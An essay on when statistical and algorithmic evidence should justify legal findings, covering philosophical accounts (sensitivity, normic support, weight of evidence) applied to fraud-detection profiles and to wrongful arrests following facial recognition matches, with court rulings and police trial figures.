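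Courts may reject statistical evidence but accept other evidence that is no more reliable. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two lawsuits over a bus accident. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. The risk of a mistaken finding is the same in both cases, but a court will typically find against the company only in the first.

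A real lawsuit ended the same way, as the philosopher Martin Smith describes in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* In 1941 a bus forced a Massachusetts driver to swerve into a parked car and did not stop. She sued the only company that ran a bus line on that street. The state's highest court accepted that the "mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favoured her claim, but ruled that this was not enough.

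### A causal link between the evidence and the act

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suspected that people reject purely statistical evidence because it lacks a causal connection to the act. In her example, a taxi forces a driver off the road at night, and six of the ten taxis in town are red. Those numbers have no causal connection to what happened on the road. But if a witness says the taxi looked red, the taxi's colour would explain his testimony. Evidence can also point to a cause of the act, such as a drunken party that the red taxi company gave its drivers that evening. Or the evidence and the act can share a cause, as when a red taxi crashes four blocks further on and its driver appears drunk, since his drunkenness could explain both incidents.

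Her reason for caring about causes begins with what people do when they claim to know something:

1. Someone who says "I know" invites others to rely on it. If a mistake would be costly, the speaker should be more or less sure of having a guarantee that the claim is true, so that being right is not just luck.
2. A high proportion gives no guarantee about an individual case.
3. Evidence with the right causal link can give one.
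4. A jury that declares a defendant guilty is also doing something on which a great deal depends.
5. A jury should therefore have evidence with a causal link to the act before it convicts.

Thomson supports the second step with a lottery example. Bert holds five of the 100 tickets, so his friend Alfred is right to think it 95% probable that Bert will lose. But if Alfred says he knows Bert will lose, and Bert throws his tickets away, Bert has a complaint against him even if all five tickets lose. An agency that fines Tom on the basis of his profile has the same kind of grounds as Alfred, and is also 95% likely to be right.

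Thomson accepts some statistics as evidence about individual cases. If an employer's workforce differs widely in race from the local population, she counts that difference as evidence about its refusal to hire a particular applicant, because an intention to discriminate could explain both. Some parts of a risk profile could qualify too. Tom's postcode has no obvious causal link to any fraud, but if ten other claimants use his bank account, a fraud ring could explain both the shared account and a false claim in his name.

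Thomson's account has trouble with honest mistakes by courts. Suppose the witness against the Blue Bus Company made up her story and the bus belonged to another firm. The colour of the bus did not cause her testimony, yet Smith argues that a court with no reason to doubt her could properly rely on it. Thomson can reply that people need only be more or less sure that they have a guarantee. But then someone has to decide how sure they must be, which brings back a probability threshold.

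### Would the agency have accused him anyway?

A belief is sensitive if its holder would most probably not have held it had it been false. Enoch and colleagues apply this to a stadium where only ten of 1,000 spectators bought tickets. If a court convicts John, one of the spectators, on the basis of that proportion, its belief in his guilt is not sensitive, because the proportion would have been almost the same had he bought a ticket, and the court would still have convicted him. A belief based on a video of John climbing the fence would be sensitive, because the video would most probably not exist if he had paid. A belief that Tom is dishonest, based on his profile, is no more sensitive than one based on the stadium figures, because his age, postcode and occupation would have been the same had he been honest.

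Enoch and colleagues think courts should value sensitivity for practical reasons, not for its own sake. John gains almost nothing by buying a ticket at the gate if he expects a court to convict him because of what the rest of the crowd did.

Suppose Tom can gain £500 by hiding some earnings, and the fine for fraud is £2,000. If the agency fines everyone with his profile, he pays £2,000 whatever he does, so he is £500 better off if he cheats. If the agency instead examines bank records, catches 90% of cheats and wrongly fines 1% of honest claimants, cheating costs him £1,300 on average (90% of £2,000, less the £500), while honesty costs him £20 (1% of £2,000). Fining people by profile can therefore give them a reason to commit fraud, even when 95% of those fined are guilty.

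This argument is weaker if the profile includes things Tom controls. If it counts late reports of earnings, he has a reason to report on time. Enoch and colleagues acknowledge such complications, and they accept that when the incentives do not favour excluding a statistic, the law has no reason to treat it as second-rate.

Smith objects that sensitivity gives the wrong result in some cases. In his example, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and only one of them has paid. The police stop Joe with a television and know nothing else about him. Suppose Joe stole it on impulse. If he hadn't, he would have gone home without one, and there would have been no evidence against him. The evidence is therefore sensitive, but a court still shouldn't convict him on it. Conversely, a witness might truthfully report a Blue Bus but have a grudge that would have led her to blame the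 company anyway. Her evidence is not sensitive, but a court unaware of the grudge could accept it.

A court also cannot tell whether the evidence against Joe is sensitive without first deciding whether he is guilty. If he is the one customer who paid, he is innocent and the evidence against him exists anyway, so it is not sensitive. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) maintain that their account can handle the counterexamples. Part of their earlier answer was that even good statistical evidence fails the sensitivity test, while a bad witness's testimony may also fail it.

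### Which mistakes need an explanation?

Smith's own proposal, normic support, can be applied without knowing who is guilty. Evidence normically supports a conclusion if the evidence being true and the conclusion false would need more explanation than both being true. If an eyewitness says the bus was blue and it wasn't, there must be some explanation, such as a lie or a false logo. If the company owns 90% of the buses and the bus belonged to someone else, no special explanation is needed, just as none is needed when a particular lottery ticket wins. Likewise, Tom being honest would need no special explanation, because five in every 100 people with his profile are honest.

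Smith offers this as a necessary condition for a verdict of guilt or liability, and it can operate alongside a probability threshold. Without one, it would give very little protection against automated errors. Ruth's wage mismatch meets the standard because it would need an explanation if she were honest, yet most flags like hers involved honest claimants. Smith accepts that a conclusion can have normic support and still be improbable when many different things could have gone wrong and one of them probably has.

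DNA evidence is a difficult case for Smith. In a cold hit, police match DNA from a crime scene to someone in a database whom nothing else connects to the crime. If that person is innocent, the match may be a coincidence, which needs no explanation. Smith therefore accepts that his standard would prevent a conviction on the match alone. Some American appeals courts allow such convictions. In 2008 a Missouri judge wrote that a match could be enough where the chance of another source was one in a quintillion (a billion billion) and casual contact could not explain the DNA.

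The rarity of the DNA profile matters. Suppose one person in 100 million shares it and the country has 50 million other people who could have left the sample. On average, 0.5 of them will match. If everyone was equally likely to be the source before the search, the probability that the matching man is the source is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%. If only one person in a quintillion shares the profile, a coincidence is so unlikely that a laboratory mix-up is a much bigger worry. Yet Smith's test gives the same answer in both cases, because a coincidence needs no explanation, however improbable it is.

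Di Bello argues in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if cold hits fail Smith's test, so does virtually every other kind of evidence used at trial. Blome-Tillmann offers a counterexample in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox* and concludes that normic support does not explain the reluctance to rely on bare statistics. Enoch and colleagues ask why the law should care whether a mistake would need explaining, since it harms the defendant just as much either way.

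### Knowledge and accuracy

Another answer is that a court needs knowledge before it finds against anyone. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that people can know probabilities as well as facts. On her view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a civil court must know that the defendant is at least 50% likely to be liable. A criminal court must know that the defendant is guilty, or at least that guilt is extremely likely.

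This solves the rodeo case only if the organisers do not know that the spectator they sue has probably not paid. It is hard to see why they wouldn't know this, since they know how many people paid and that they picked him at random. Smith would not let anyone conclude that Joe is a thief, but thinks a person could perhaps justifiably believe that Joe is very likely to be one. If that belief can also be knowledge, Moss's civil standard would allow the verdict she wants to prevent.

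*Statistical Evidence, Assertions and Responsibility* gives a reason for requiring knowledge for a finding of guilt. Such a finding is an assertion, and according to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, people should assert only what they know. But nobody can know something false, so a jury that convicts an innocent man on excellent forged evidence would break the rule despite doing everything right. *Norms of criminal conviction* argues along these lines that a juror can properly vote to convict even if the verdict turns out to be false.

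The most serious objection to requiring knowledge is that doing so could make decisions less accurate. Enoch and colleagues ask readers to choose the criminal courts under which their children will live. System A convicts only when it has knowledge, or something close to it. System B doesn't meet that standard but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing System A would be a kind of fetishism, and *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* repeats the charge. Few parents would choose A if B were more accurate. An agency should therefore not prefer a caseworker's hunch to a statistic merely because the hunch is about Tom personally.

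### Could the intuition be wrong?

Some defenders of probability thresholds conclude that people are biased against statistics. Eyewitnesses make many mistakes, and a court that gave more weight to measured frequencies might convict fewer innocent people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few writers have defended this position. Anyone who holds it consistently must let the rodeo organisers collect from all 1,000 spectators and let the state convict all 100 prisoners.

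Other defenders deny that the probability is as high as it seems. Tom belongs to many groups at once. If 95% of people with his profile commit fraud, but only 1% of people who have claimed for ten years without an error do, the agency cannot infer from either figure how common fraud is among people in both groups. This is known as the reference class problem. The agency could look only at people in both groups, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable rate. The problem also affects other evidence, such as eyewitness testimony, because a witness who gives a detailed description may also be nervous.

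Fining everyone with Tom's profile is also open to a fairness objection, even if the 95% is correct. Among 1,000 people with that profile, 50 are honest, and the agency would fine all of them. Honest claimants with a different profile would not face that risk. Marcello Di Bello and the philosopher Collin O'Neil have made a similar objection to letting demographic information raise the starting probability of guilt in a trial, because innocent people from some groups would then face a higher risk of conviction on the same evidence.

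The legal scholar David Kaye suggested that the lack of other evidence is itself suspicious. If someone sues the Blue Bus Company and produces only its market share, the court may wonder why she didn't look for a witness or ask for the drivers' timetables, and should then lower its estimate of the probability that the company is liable. This is a sensible response to the bus case, but it doesn't apply to the prison case, where nobody has failed to look for evidence.

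### Weight of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished how probable the evidence makes a conclusion from how much relevant evidence there is, which he called the weight of the evidence. New relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

Cohen complained that an ordinary probability doesn't show how little evidence is behind it. The probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to one, so if a vague rumour makes it only 10% likely that a suspect spent the night in a bar, the probability that he didn't seems to be 90%, even though the rumour is hardly strong evidence that he stayed away. Defenders of probability rightly reply that the likelihood ratio avoids this mistake, because the rumour's ratio is close to 1 and so it adds little support to either claim. But someone who sees only the final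 90% still can't tell whether it came from one rumour or from a month of inquiries.

The law professor Dale Nance (2016) argues that weight should be a requirement for trials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a decision should rest on all the evidence one would reasonably expect from a conscientious investigation.

#### Two files at 90%

Suppose one in ten claims that reach an agency's investigators is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud start at 1:9. A payroll database shows wages that Carl, a claimant, did not declare. If this result has a likelihood ratio of 81, the odds rise to 9:1, a probability of 90%, and the investigator closes the file.

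Beth's file begins with the same database result, but her investigator continues to gather evidence. Beth gives a convincing account in an interview, but her bank records show regular deposits of about the right size. She says she was at a clinic during one of the shifts, and the clinic partly confirms it. The table shows an invented likelihood ratio for each result, assuming the results are independent.

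| Evidence | Carl | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll database | 81 | 81 |
| Interview | none | 1/3 |
| Bank records | none | 9 |
| Alibi check | none | 1/3 |
| Combined likelihood ratio | 81 | 81 |
| Probability of fraud | 90% | 90% |

The new evidence about Beth cancels out, so both files end at 90%. But Carl's probability could still change a lot. If his interview and alibi went as well as Beth's and his bank records looked clean (a ratio of 1/9), his odds would fall from 9:1 to 1:9, a probability of 10%.

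The bank records alone would make a large difference over many cases. Suppose 90 of 100 files like Carl's are fraudulent, and the records look clean for nine of the ten honest claimants and nine of the 90 fraudulent ones. Fraud is then 50% likely in the 18 files with clean records and about 99% likely in the other 82. The average is still 90%, so the original figure was correct. If a wrongful fine is four times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold for a fine is 80%. Without the records, the agency fines all 100 people, including ten who are honest. With them, it fines 82 people, only one of whom is honest, and misses nine fraudulent claimants.

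If getting those records takes a few minutes, Carl's investigator closed the inquiry prematurely. The mistake is visible in the blank entries in Carl's column but not in the 90% probability, which is the same for Beth, whose investigator did the work. Someone who reasons only with probabilities could also discover the mistake by working out what each missing check might find, but they would first need to know which checks were missing.

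We can detect premature closure by assessing the weight of the evidence, but weight does not explain why convicting all 100 prisoners seems wrong, because no further evidence is available in the prison case.

#### Can anyone measure weight?

Some courts will convict on a DNA match with very little other evidence. One way to reconcile this with the importance of weight is that a strong enough match leaves few checks that could change the result. If the match has a likelihood ratio in the billions, clean bank records with a ratio of 1/9 hardly matter. A prison register showing that the suspect was in a cell on the night of the crime would matter, and checking it takes one phone call. A file with excellent DNA evidence can therefore still be closed too soon if nobody has made that check.

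There is no agreed way to measure weight. Counting documents doesn't work, because copies of one record add no new evidence. The agency could list the expected checks and count how many its staff have completed, but it could then make a file look complete by shortening the list. HMRC's decision to drop the payroll check from its Child Benefit scheme shows how easily an agency can remove a check.

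Some philosophers instead measure how stable the probability is, meaning how far new evidence could move it. But some imaginable evidence could move almost any probability. A confession by someone else, for example, would lower both Beth's 90% and Carl's. The measure therefore has to limit which evidence counts, and the obvious choice is to count only evidence that is practical to obtain.

One could also measure how much harm the best missing check would prevent, as in the detention example. In the 100 files above, the agency does 40 units of harm without the bank records (ten wrongful fines at four units each) and 13 units with them (one wrongful fine and nine missed frauds), so the check would prevent 27 units. But if a wrongful fine were only as bad as a missed fraud, the harm would be ten units either way, and the same files would count as complete. Keynes had something different in mind,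 since the amount of evidence in a file does not depend on the size of a fine.

An agency can manage without an exact measure of the weight of evidence. If officials record the checks they leave out, as they might to guard against hindsight bias, a reviewer can see that Carl's file has less weight than Beth's.

### From a lead to a finding

Each account would set a different test for an automated system that marks someone as a likely fraudster.

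| Account | What the agency would need before a finding |
|---|---|
| Causal link | Evidence that the fraud would help to explain, or that would help to explain the fraud |
| Sensitivity | Evidence that would most probably have been different if the person were honest |
| Normic support | Evidence that would need a special explanation if the person were honest |
| Knowledge | Enough evidence to know that the person committed fraud, or very probably did |
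| Probability alone | A reliable probability above the threshold |
| Weight | The results of the checks that a conscientious investigator would make |

Tom's profile clearly meets the standard only if probability is all that counts. On every other account, it is at most a reason to open his file. Ruth's mismatch concerns her own claim, but fraud is only 15% likely. An agency that wanted to avoid treating either as enough would require some evidence about what the person did, a probability above the threshold, and a record of the checks.

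Sensitivity is easier to test in a program than in a single trial. The agency could take closed cases of proven fraud and change the records to what they would have shown if the claimants had been honest, keeping details such as age and postcode the same. If the program still marks most of the altered cases as fraud, its output depends mainly on who the claimants are, and the agency should not base any penalty on it. This test would show whether honesty affects the program's output, but not whether any particular accusation is right.

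For normic support, the program could list the innocent explanations for a flag, and staff could check each one. The knowledge test is harder to automate because it is disputed whether a program can know anything. An official would therefore have to be in a position to know, and a score of 0.95 without reasons would not put the official in that position.

The accounts lead to different decisions when no more evidence can be gathered. Suppose a flood destroys the records of 100 claimants, and the agency knows only that 99 of them committed fraud. It may fine all 100 if probability alone is enough, but it must let all 100 go if it needs evidence about what each person did, even though it knows that only one of them is innocent.

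## Independent corroboration: the case of facial recognition

Evidence corroborates a first source when its possible errors do not depend on that source's errors. American police have wrongly arrested people after facial recognition searches even when they had a second piece of evidence, such as a witness who picked out the suspect's photograph. The witness could be wrong for the same reason as the search, because an innocent man whose face a program matches to the culprit's will often look like the culprit to people too.

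### Searching a database and scanning a crowd

In a one-to-many search, police try to name an unknown person by comparing a picture, perhaps from a shop's camera, with a database of faces. Without a minimum similarity score, the program lists the most similar faces even if the culprit isn't in the database. A search for a murder suspect in Cleveland, Ohio, returned eight photographs, according to Boing Boing's *Cleveland cops ruin murder case by using AI to get search warrant* (2025). Two showed the man police came to suspect, and another showed a man cycling behind a statue in Minneapolis. Low scores may mean that the culprit isn't in the database, but an innocent look-alike can also score highly.

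With a live watch-list, police first compile a list of people they want to find, and software then compares each face that passes a camera with that list. Most passers-by are not on it, so the software should usually return no match. Western Australia Police tried this from June to October 2026, with cameras on or beside marked vans and a list of about 4,000 people. The list could include missing people as well as people with outstanding warrants, and officers had to check every alert before acting, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*.

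The table combines the police's interim figures, from Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*, with the final figures, from Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results*.

| | First three months | Whole trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Incorrect alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Incorrect alerts as a share of faces | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
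| Incorrect alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| Arrests | 79 | 122 |

The police reported the errors as a share of faces scanned, which measures how likely the system is to mistake a passer-by for someone on the list. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that were wrong, which was about one in 32. If nobody on the list had walked past the cameras, the same nine errors would still have been about 0.00065% of faces, but every alert would have been wrong.

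Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, proposes a different measure. In Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026), he argues that the error rate will become clear only once courts have dealt with the 122 people arrested, and that it would be 50% if half of them escaped conviction. This counts every acquittal as a misidentification, though a court can acquit someone the program identified correctly. At least 36 of the arrests involved outstanding warrants, so in those cases the officers mainly had to establish who the person was, not whether they were guilty.

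Police commissioner Col Blanch said the nine incorrect alerts led to conversations but no arrests. A person standing next to the van can show a driving licence, a quick check that doesn't depend on the camera. Sarah Schwartz of the Human Rights Law Centre counters that each of the nine is a real person whom police may stop and question because a program was wrong, and she doubts that scanning more than a million people is proportionate. The figures leave out anyone on the list who walked past without triggering an alert, so they don't show what share of wanted people the system catches.

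Other live systems have done much worse. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, 2,554 of 2,632 alerts (97%) were wrong, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* (2025). But South Wales Police had no incorrect alerts in 2022, and Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025) reports one among 61 for Essex Police. Error rates depend on settings as well as software. A British laboratory study of the system that South Wales now uses found more false identifications when the operator lowered the minimum score for a match.

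The low error rate in Western Australia would not hold for searches of large databases, which compare each face with many more images. With 4,000 faces on the list, the trial involved about 5.5 billion comparisons and produced nine errors, or roughly one per 600 million comparisons. At that rate, about one in 16 searches of Florida's shared police database of 38.5 million images would produce a false match. False matches are probably more common in real searches, because footage of a crime is often blurred and a search may have no minimum score.

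### When a second piece of evidence adds something

Let H be the hypothesis that the candidate is the culprit, M the program's match and W a witness's choice of his photograph. The match and the choice are independent if

P(W | M, H) = P(W | H) and P(W | M, not H) = P(W | not H)

This is the independence that Wald's rule requires before an investigator multiplies likelihood ratios. If either equation fails, the correct ratio for the witness's choice is

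P(W | M, H) / P(W | M, not H)

which may be much smaller than the usual one.

Suppose a facial recognition search produces a candidate who is 20% likely to be the culprit, so the odds are 1:4. The police put his photograph in a line-up with five others, and the witness picks him. Suppose also that witnesses pick the real culprit half the time when he is in the line-up. If the police had instead suspected a man because of his car, a witness might pick him only 5% of the time if he were innocent. The witness's choice would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.50 / 0.05 = 10 and raise the odds to 10:4, a probability of 71%. But this candidate is in the line-up because he looks like the culprit, so the witness might pick him 40% of the time even if he is innocent. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25, and the probability rises only to 24%. Detectives who treat the line-up as an ordinary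 one will wrongly conclude that the candidate is probably guilty.

A larger database can make this worse, since it is more likely to contain an innocent person who looks very much like the culprit. The police could fill the line-up with people who resemble the culprit as closely as the candidate does. A witness who always picked someone would then choose an innocent candidate about one time in six. If the witness still recognised the real culprit half the time, the ratio would be 3 and the probability 43%. In practice the ratio would probably be lower, because the culprit is harder to recognise among five close look-alikes.

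Other checks differ in the same way.

| Check | How it could wrongly support the match | Does the error come from the resemblance? |
|---|---|---|
| An officer compares the two photographs | The candidate looks like the culprit | Yes |
| Another program searches with the same picture | The candidate looks like the culprit | Yes |
| A witness picks him from a line-up | The candidate looks like the culprit | Yes |
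| Phone records place him in the town | Many innocent people were there too | No |
| His fingerprints are on the forged cheque | The laboratory made a mistake | No |

Police in St. Louis, Missouri, built a case on a line-up of this kind after several men attacked a security guard at a light-rail station in December 2020. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* describes how an investigator ran a grainy image of one attacker through a facial recognition system. The camera had filmed him from above, and a hood and a medical mask covered parts of his face. The system needed a high-quality picture, according to its manual. The search returned several candidates, including Christopher Gatlin, but no other evidence connected him to the attack.

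The guard had suffered a brain injury and repeatedly told police he could not remember his attackers. When officers showed him six photographs in August 2021, he first leaned towards another man. An officer encouraged him to think about complexion and clothing, and he eventually chose Gatlin. A witness with no memory of the culprit can add almost no evidence, whoever is in the line-up. Gatlin could not pay a $75,000 bond and spent about 17 months in jail. His lawyer later obtained a body-camera recording of the session, and in February 2024 a judge suppressed the identification, so prosecutors could not use it. The charges ended the next month.

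Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in February 2023 after a carjacking victim picked her from a photo line-up. Officers had run petrol station video through facial recognition and put an old photograph of her in the line-up. She spent 10 hours in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. White's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* reports that a federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit in August 2025. Her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and the officer did not immediately know of any evidence that ruled her out as an accomplice.

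### Checks the police could have made

Robert Dillon, the Florida man rated a 93% match in a database search, gave the police a way to check the match months before his arrest. An officer phoned him in 2023 about the attempt to lure a child from a restaurant. Dillon denied any involvement and, according to WUSF, said that skin cancer had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose. The officer could have looked for the scar in the restaurant's footage, if the footage was clear enough, or asked a local officer to visit Dillon and compare him with the man in it. At least seven months passed between the call and the application for a warrant. To get the warrant, the police used the match and a restaurant employee's identification of Dillon in a line-up, which had the same weakness as the line-up in Woodruff's case. The Jacksonville sheriff's office, one of the defendants, will not comment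 while the lawsuit continues.

Calling Jalil Richardson's employer before arresting him would have been a useful check, because his time cards showed that he had been at work. The time cards would have been just as relevant to any other evidence the sheriff's office relied on. Suppose such records exist for half of innocent candidates but only 1% of guilty ones, who might have persuaded a colleague to clock in for them. Finding the records would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.02, reducing a 20% probability of guilt to about 0.5%.

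Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, was charged with bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota. The police could have asked where she was at the time. Her bank records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee while someone was defrauding a bank in Fargo. Her lawyer asked for the records only after her arrest, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Before seeking the warrant, the detective appears to have compared the suspect with Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph, but both comparisons depended on the same resemblance as the facial recognition match.

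Accounts differ about the picture that led to her. Biometric Update describes surveillance video of a woman using a fake military ID. Wendela writes in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing* that the photograph was connected to a fake ID used in the thefts and was not a confirmed image of the thief. If that is right, even a perfect match might not have identified the thief, who could have put someone else's photograph on the ID.

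Reports also differ on whether Lipps spent four, five or six months in custody, and Biometric Update's article gives all three figures. Wendela's chronology explains most of the difference. Lipps was held from July until Christmas Eve 2025, spending nearly four months in a Tennessee jail awaiting extradition and about two more in North Dakota. Counting only the time in Tennessee gives four months, and rounding up the total gives six.

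The Fargo police dispute Lipps's account of the investigation. Chief David Zibolski said that prosecutors had reviewed the case and found probable cause, and that his department does not have its own facial recognition system. In their reply to her lawsuit, the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, maintain that investigators also used other methods and deny that Heck presented the match as a positive identification. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that they accept the department had no written policy on facial recognition and gave no training in it. Prosecutors could refile the charges if new evidence appears. The other methods added little evidence if they were further comparisons of Lipps's face with the suspect's, and any that placed her in North Dakota conflict with her bank records.

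Sometimes police have independent evidence and explain it away. Jason Killinger, whom a casino in Reno, Nevada, mistook for a man it had banned, carried a driving licence in his own name. The arresting officer suggested that an employee of the state's licensing office might have conspired to give him a false one. A detective later saw from body-camera footage that the banned man was a different person, and she found no evidence of a conspiracy. According to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, court records show that she was ordered not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. A former casino guard says in a sworn statement that as many as half of the facial recognition system's alerts were false, while the casino's security director says about 10% were. Even a 10% rate is a good reason to look at the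 footage before an arrest.

The ACLU's count of at least 15 such arrests is probably too low, since defendants can't blame a search they never hear about.

### A ruling on uncorroborated matches

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue his lawsuit against Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence. Kilmer had asked the court to decide the case before either side gathered evidence. At that stage a judge must treat the plaintiff's version of events as true, so the account that follows consists of allegations, as reported by the Argentine legal news site Diario Judicial.

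On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a cheque at a bank in Florence using a Texas driving licence. The cashier thought the licence was fake and refused, and the bank's cameras filmed the man's face clearly. Kilmer ran a still through facial recognition software, which linked it to a police photograph of Osorio and to a Facebook profile in another name. Osorio lived in Nebraska. He and the man in the video were both black and had facial hair, but their heads, haircuts, features and skin tone were different. Kilmer wrote in his sworn complaint that he had found the photograph using investigative tools and that the two men matched, but he did not mention facial recognition.

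Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025, and he was in custody until he made bail on 24 January. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he had been working in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque. ID Tech dates the arrest to 2024, but January 2025 fits the rest of Diario Judicial's detailed chronology.

A warrant normally protects an officer against a claim of false arrest. That protection fails if the officer knowingly or recklessly made false or misleading statements to obtain the warrant, and the remaining facts would not have amounted to probable cause. Meredith found that, apart from the reference to investigative tools and the claim that the photographs matched, Kilmer's complaint described the crime but did not connect Osorio to it. He ruled that the constitutional ban on unreasonable seizures does not allow an arrest based on "nothing more than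 an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

Kilmer relied on an earlier case in which an officer's failure to verify information did not make an arrest unlawful. Meredith replied that the information in that case came from an FBI file and that nobody had accused that officer of misleading a judge. Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that no court had ruled against an officer for relying only on facial recognition. Meredith answered that some violations are too obvious to need a precedent. He gave the example of a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each person in the street, then seeks a warrant for the one it indicates.

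The comparison understates how strong facial recognition evidence can be. The toy's answers have a likelihood ratio of 1, while a match between two clear photographs can have a very high one. Meredith accepted that the software is probably more reliable than the toy, but he objected to trusting either without question. His ruling has firmer support in the policy of Kilmer's own department, which treated a match as a lead that could not establish probable cause without further investigation.

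Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and he could still obtain immunity if the evidence differs from the allegations. The ruling also leaves open what counts as corroboration. Kilmer's complaint did not rely on a witness, whereas the officer in Woodruff's case had a victim who picked out Woodruff's photograph. A detective could conclude from the two decisions that he should show every match to a witness, even though this might raise the probability of guilt only from 20% to 24%.

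### What the judge gets to see

Before signing a warrant, a judge can ask for corroboration only if the police disclose in the application where the suspect's name came from. In the Cleveland case, police investigating a killing in February 2024 obtained footage from a nearby shop of someone who matched the suspect's description. A state intelligence unit ran the footage through Clearview AI's software, according to ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology*. The police then got a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home, where they say they found the murder weapon.

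A county judge suppressed the gun after defence lawyers argued that the application was misleading and relied on inadmissible evidence. Prosecutors appealed, writing that the decision had left no reasonable possibility of prosecuting the case effectively. On appeal, the ACLU and a national association of defence lawyers supported Tolbert and argued that the police had improperly hidden their use of facial recognition.

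If the gun is the murder weapon, it is strong evidence and independent of the facial recognition match, since resembling the killer would not explain having the weapon at home. But the police did not have the gun when they applied for the warrant, so it could not justify the search that found it. Skipping a check can also harm the victim's family. If Tolbert is guilty, an honest warrant application supported by one independent fact might have secured the evidence that prosecutors may now be unable to use.

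An Arizona trooper disclosed his use of AI, but the court still lacked the information it needed. He arrested Anthony Quidera on 29 October 2026 after reportedly seeing his car travel at over 100 mph in a 65 mph zone. His report described a smell of alcohol, open containers and all six signs of impairment in an eye test. It ended with a note that he had written it with help from an AI tool called Truleo. According to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*, the court commissioner, Daniel Fenzel, could not tell which statements were the trooper's own because nobody had attached his original account. Fenzel ordered Quidera's release.

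The observations would be strong evidence if the trooper made them, and the release may have put a dangerous driver back on the road. Prosecutors later charged Quidera. Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI* adds that he reportedly missed his court date. The police department says that officers check AI drafts against body-camera recordings and that supervisors review them. These checks may make the reports accurate, but they don't let a court verify them. A model's version of an officer's account is not a second source, and it may contain something the officer never said. Attaching the trooper's original account would probably have answered the commissioner's question.

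### Rules that require more than a match

The most common rule, used by Western Australia Police and the Florence department, is that a match alone cannot justify an arrest. Detroit, which changed its practice after Woodruff's arrest and another case, goes further. According to White, its police will no longer make an arrest based solely on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that came from a facial recognition search. The second restriction covers a situation that the Kentucky ruling left open. In 2024, Detroit also paid $300,000 to a man whom police had wrongly accused of shoplifting after a face search.

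States regulate police use of facial recognition unevenly. Kentucky passed *An Act relating to use of facial recognition technology* in 2022, and a model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet limits police to algorithms that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, has evaluated. The policy sets a minimum accuracy for all demographic groups but leaves the percentage blank. It also requires police to keep records of every search in line with the rules on evidence that could help a defendant. Those records may do more to prevent wrongful convictions than the accuracy requirement, because even a very accurate program returns the wrong person when the culprit isn't in the database. A New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech. North Dakota had no law on AI in police investigations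 when Lipps's case became public.

Some companies set their own conditions. Clearview requires police to acknowledge that its results are "indicative and not definitive" and to do further research before acting. Amazon prohibits police from using its face comparison feature in criminal investigations, but Gatlin's lawsuit alleges that the St. Louis system used Amazon's software. Amazon says it does not know how the police used the software.

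In the Minnesota Law Review, Fan (2025) proposes three changes. Courts would update the probable cause standard for arrests that begin with a database identification, prosecutors would tell defendants about the search before trial, and expert witnesses would explain to juries how such identifications can fail. Disclosure would help defendants like Tolbert, but it comes too late to prevent months in jail before trial, so the change to probable cause would matter more to someone in Lipps's position.

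Most of the evidence about compliance comes from lawsuits, which reveal some failures but not how often detectives follow the rules. In Florence, a written policy did not prevent the conduct that Osorio alleges. West Fargo's police, by contrast, declined to seek charges against Lipps without corroboration. Western Australia's police plan to evaluate their own trial, and Biometric Update doubts that they will criticize it, since they have already called it a success. An outside auditor could randomly sample searches and record, for each arrest that followed, what other evidence the police had when they applied for the warrant.

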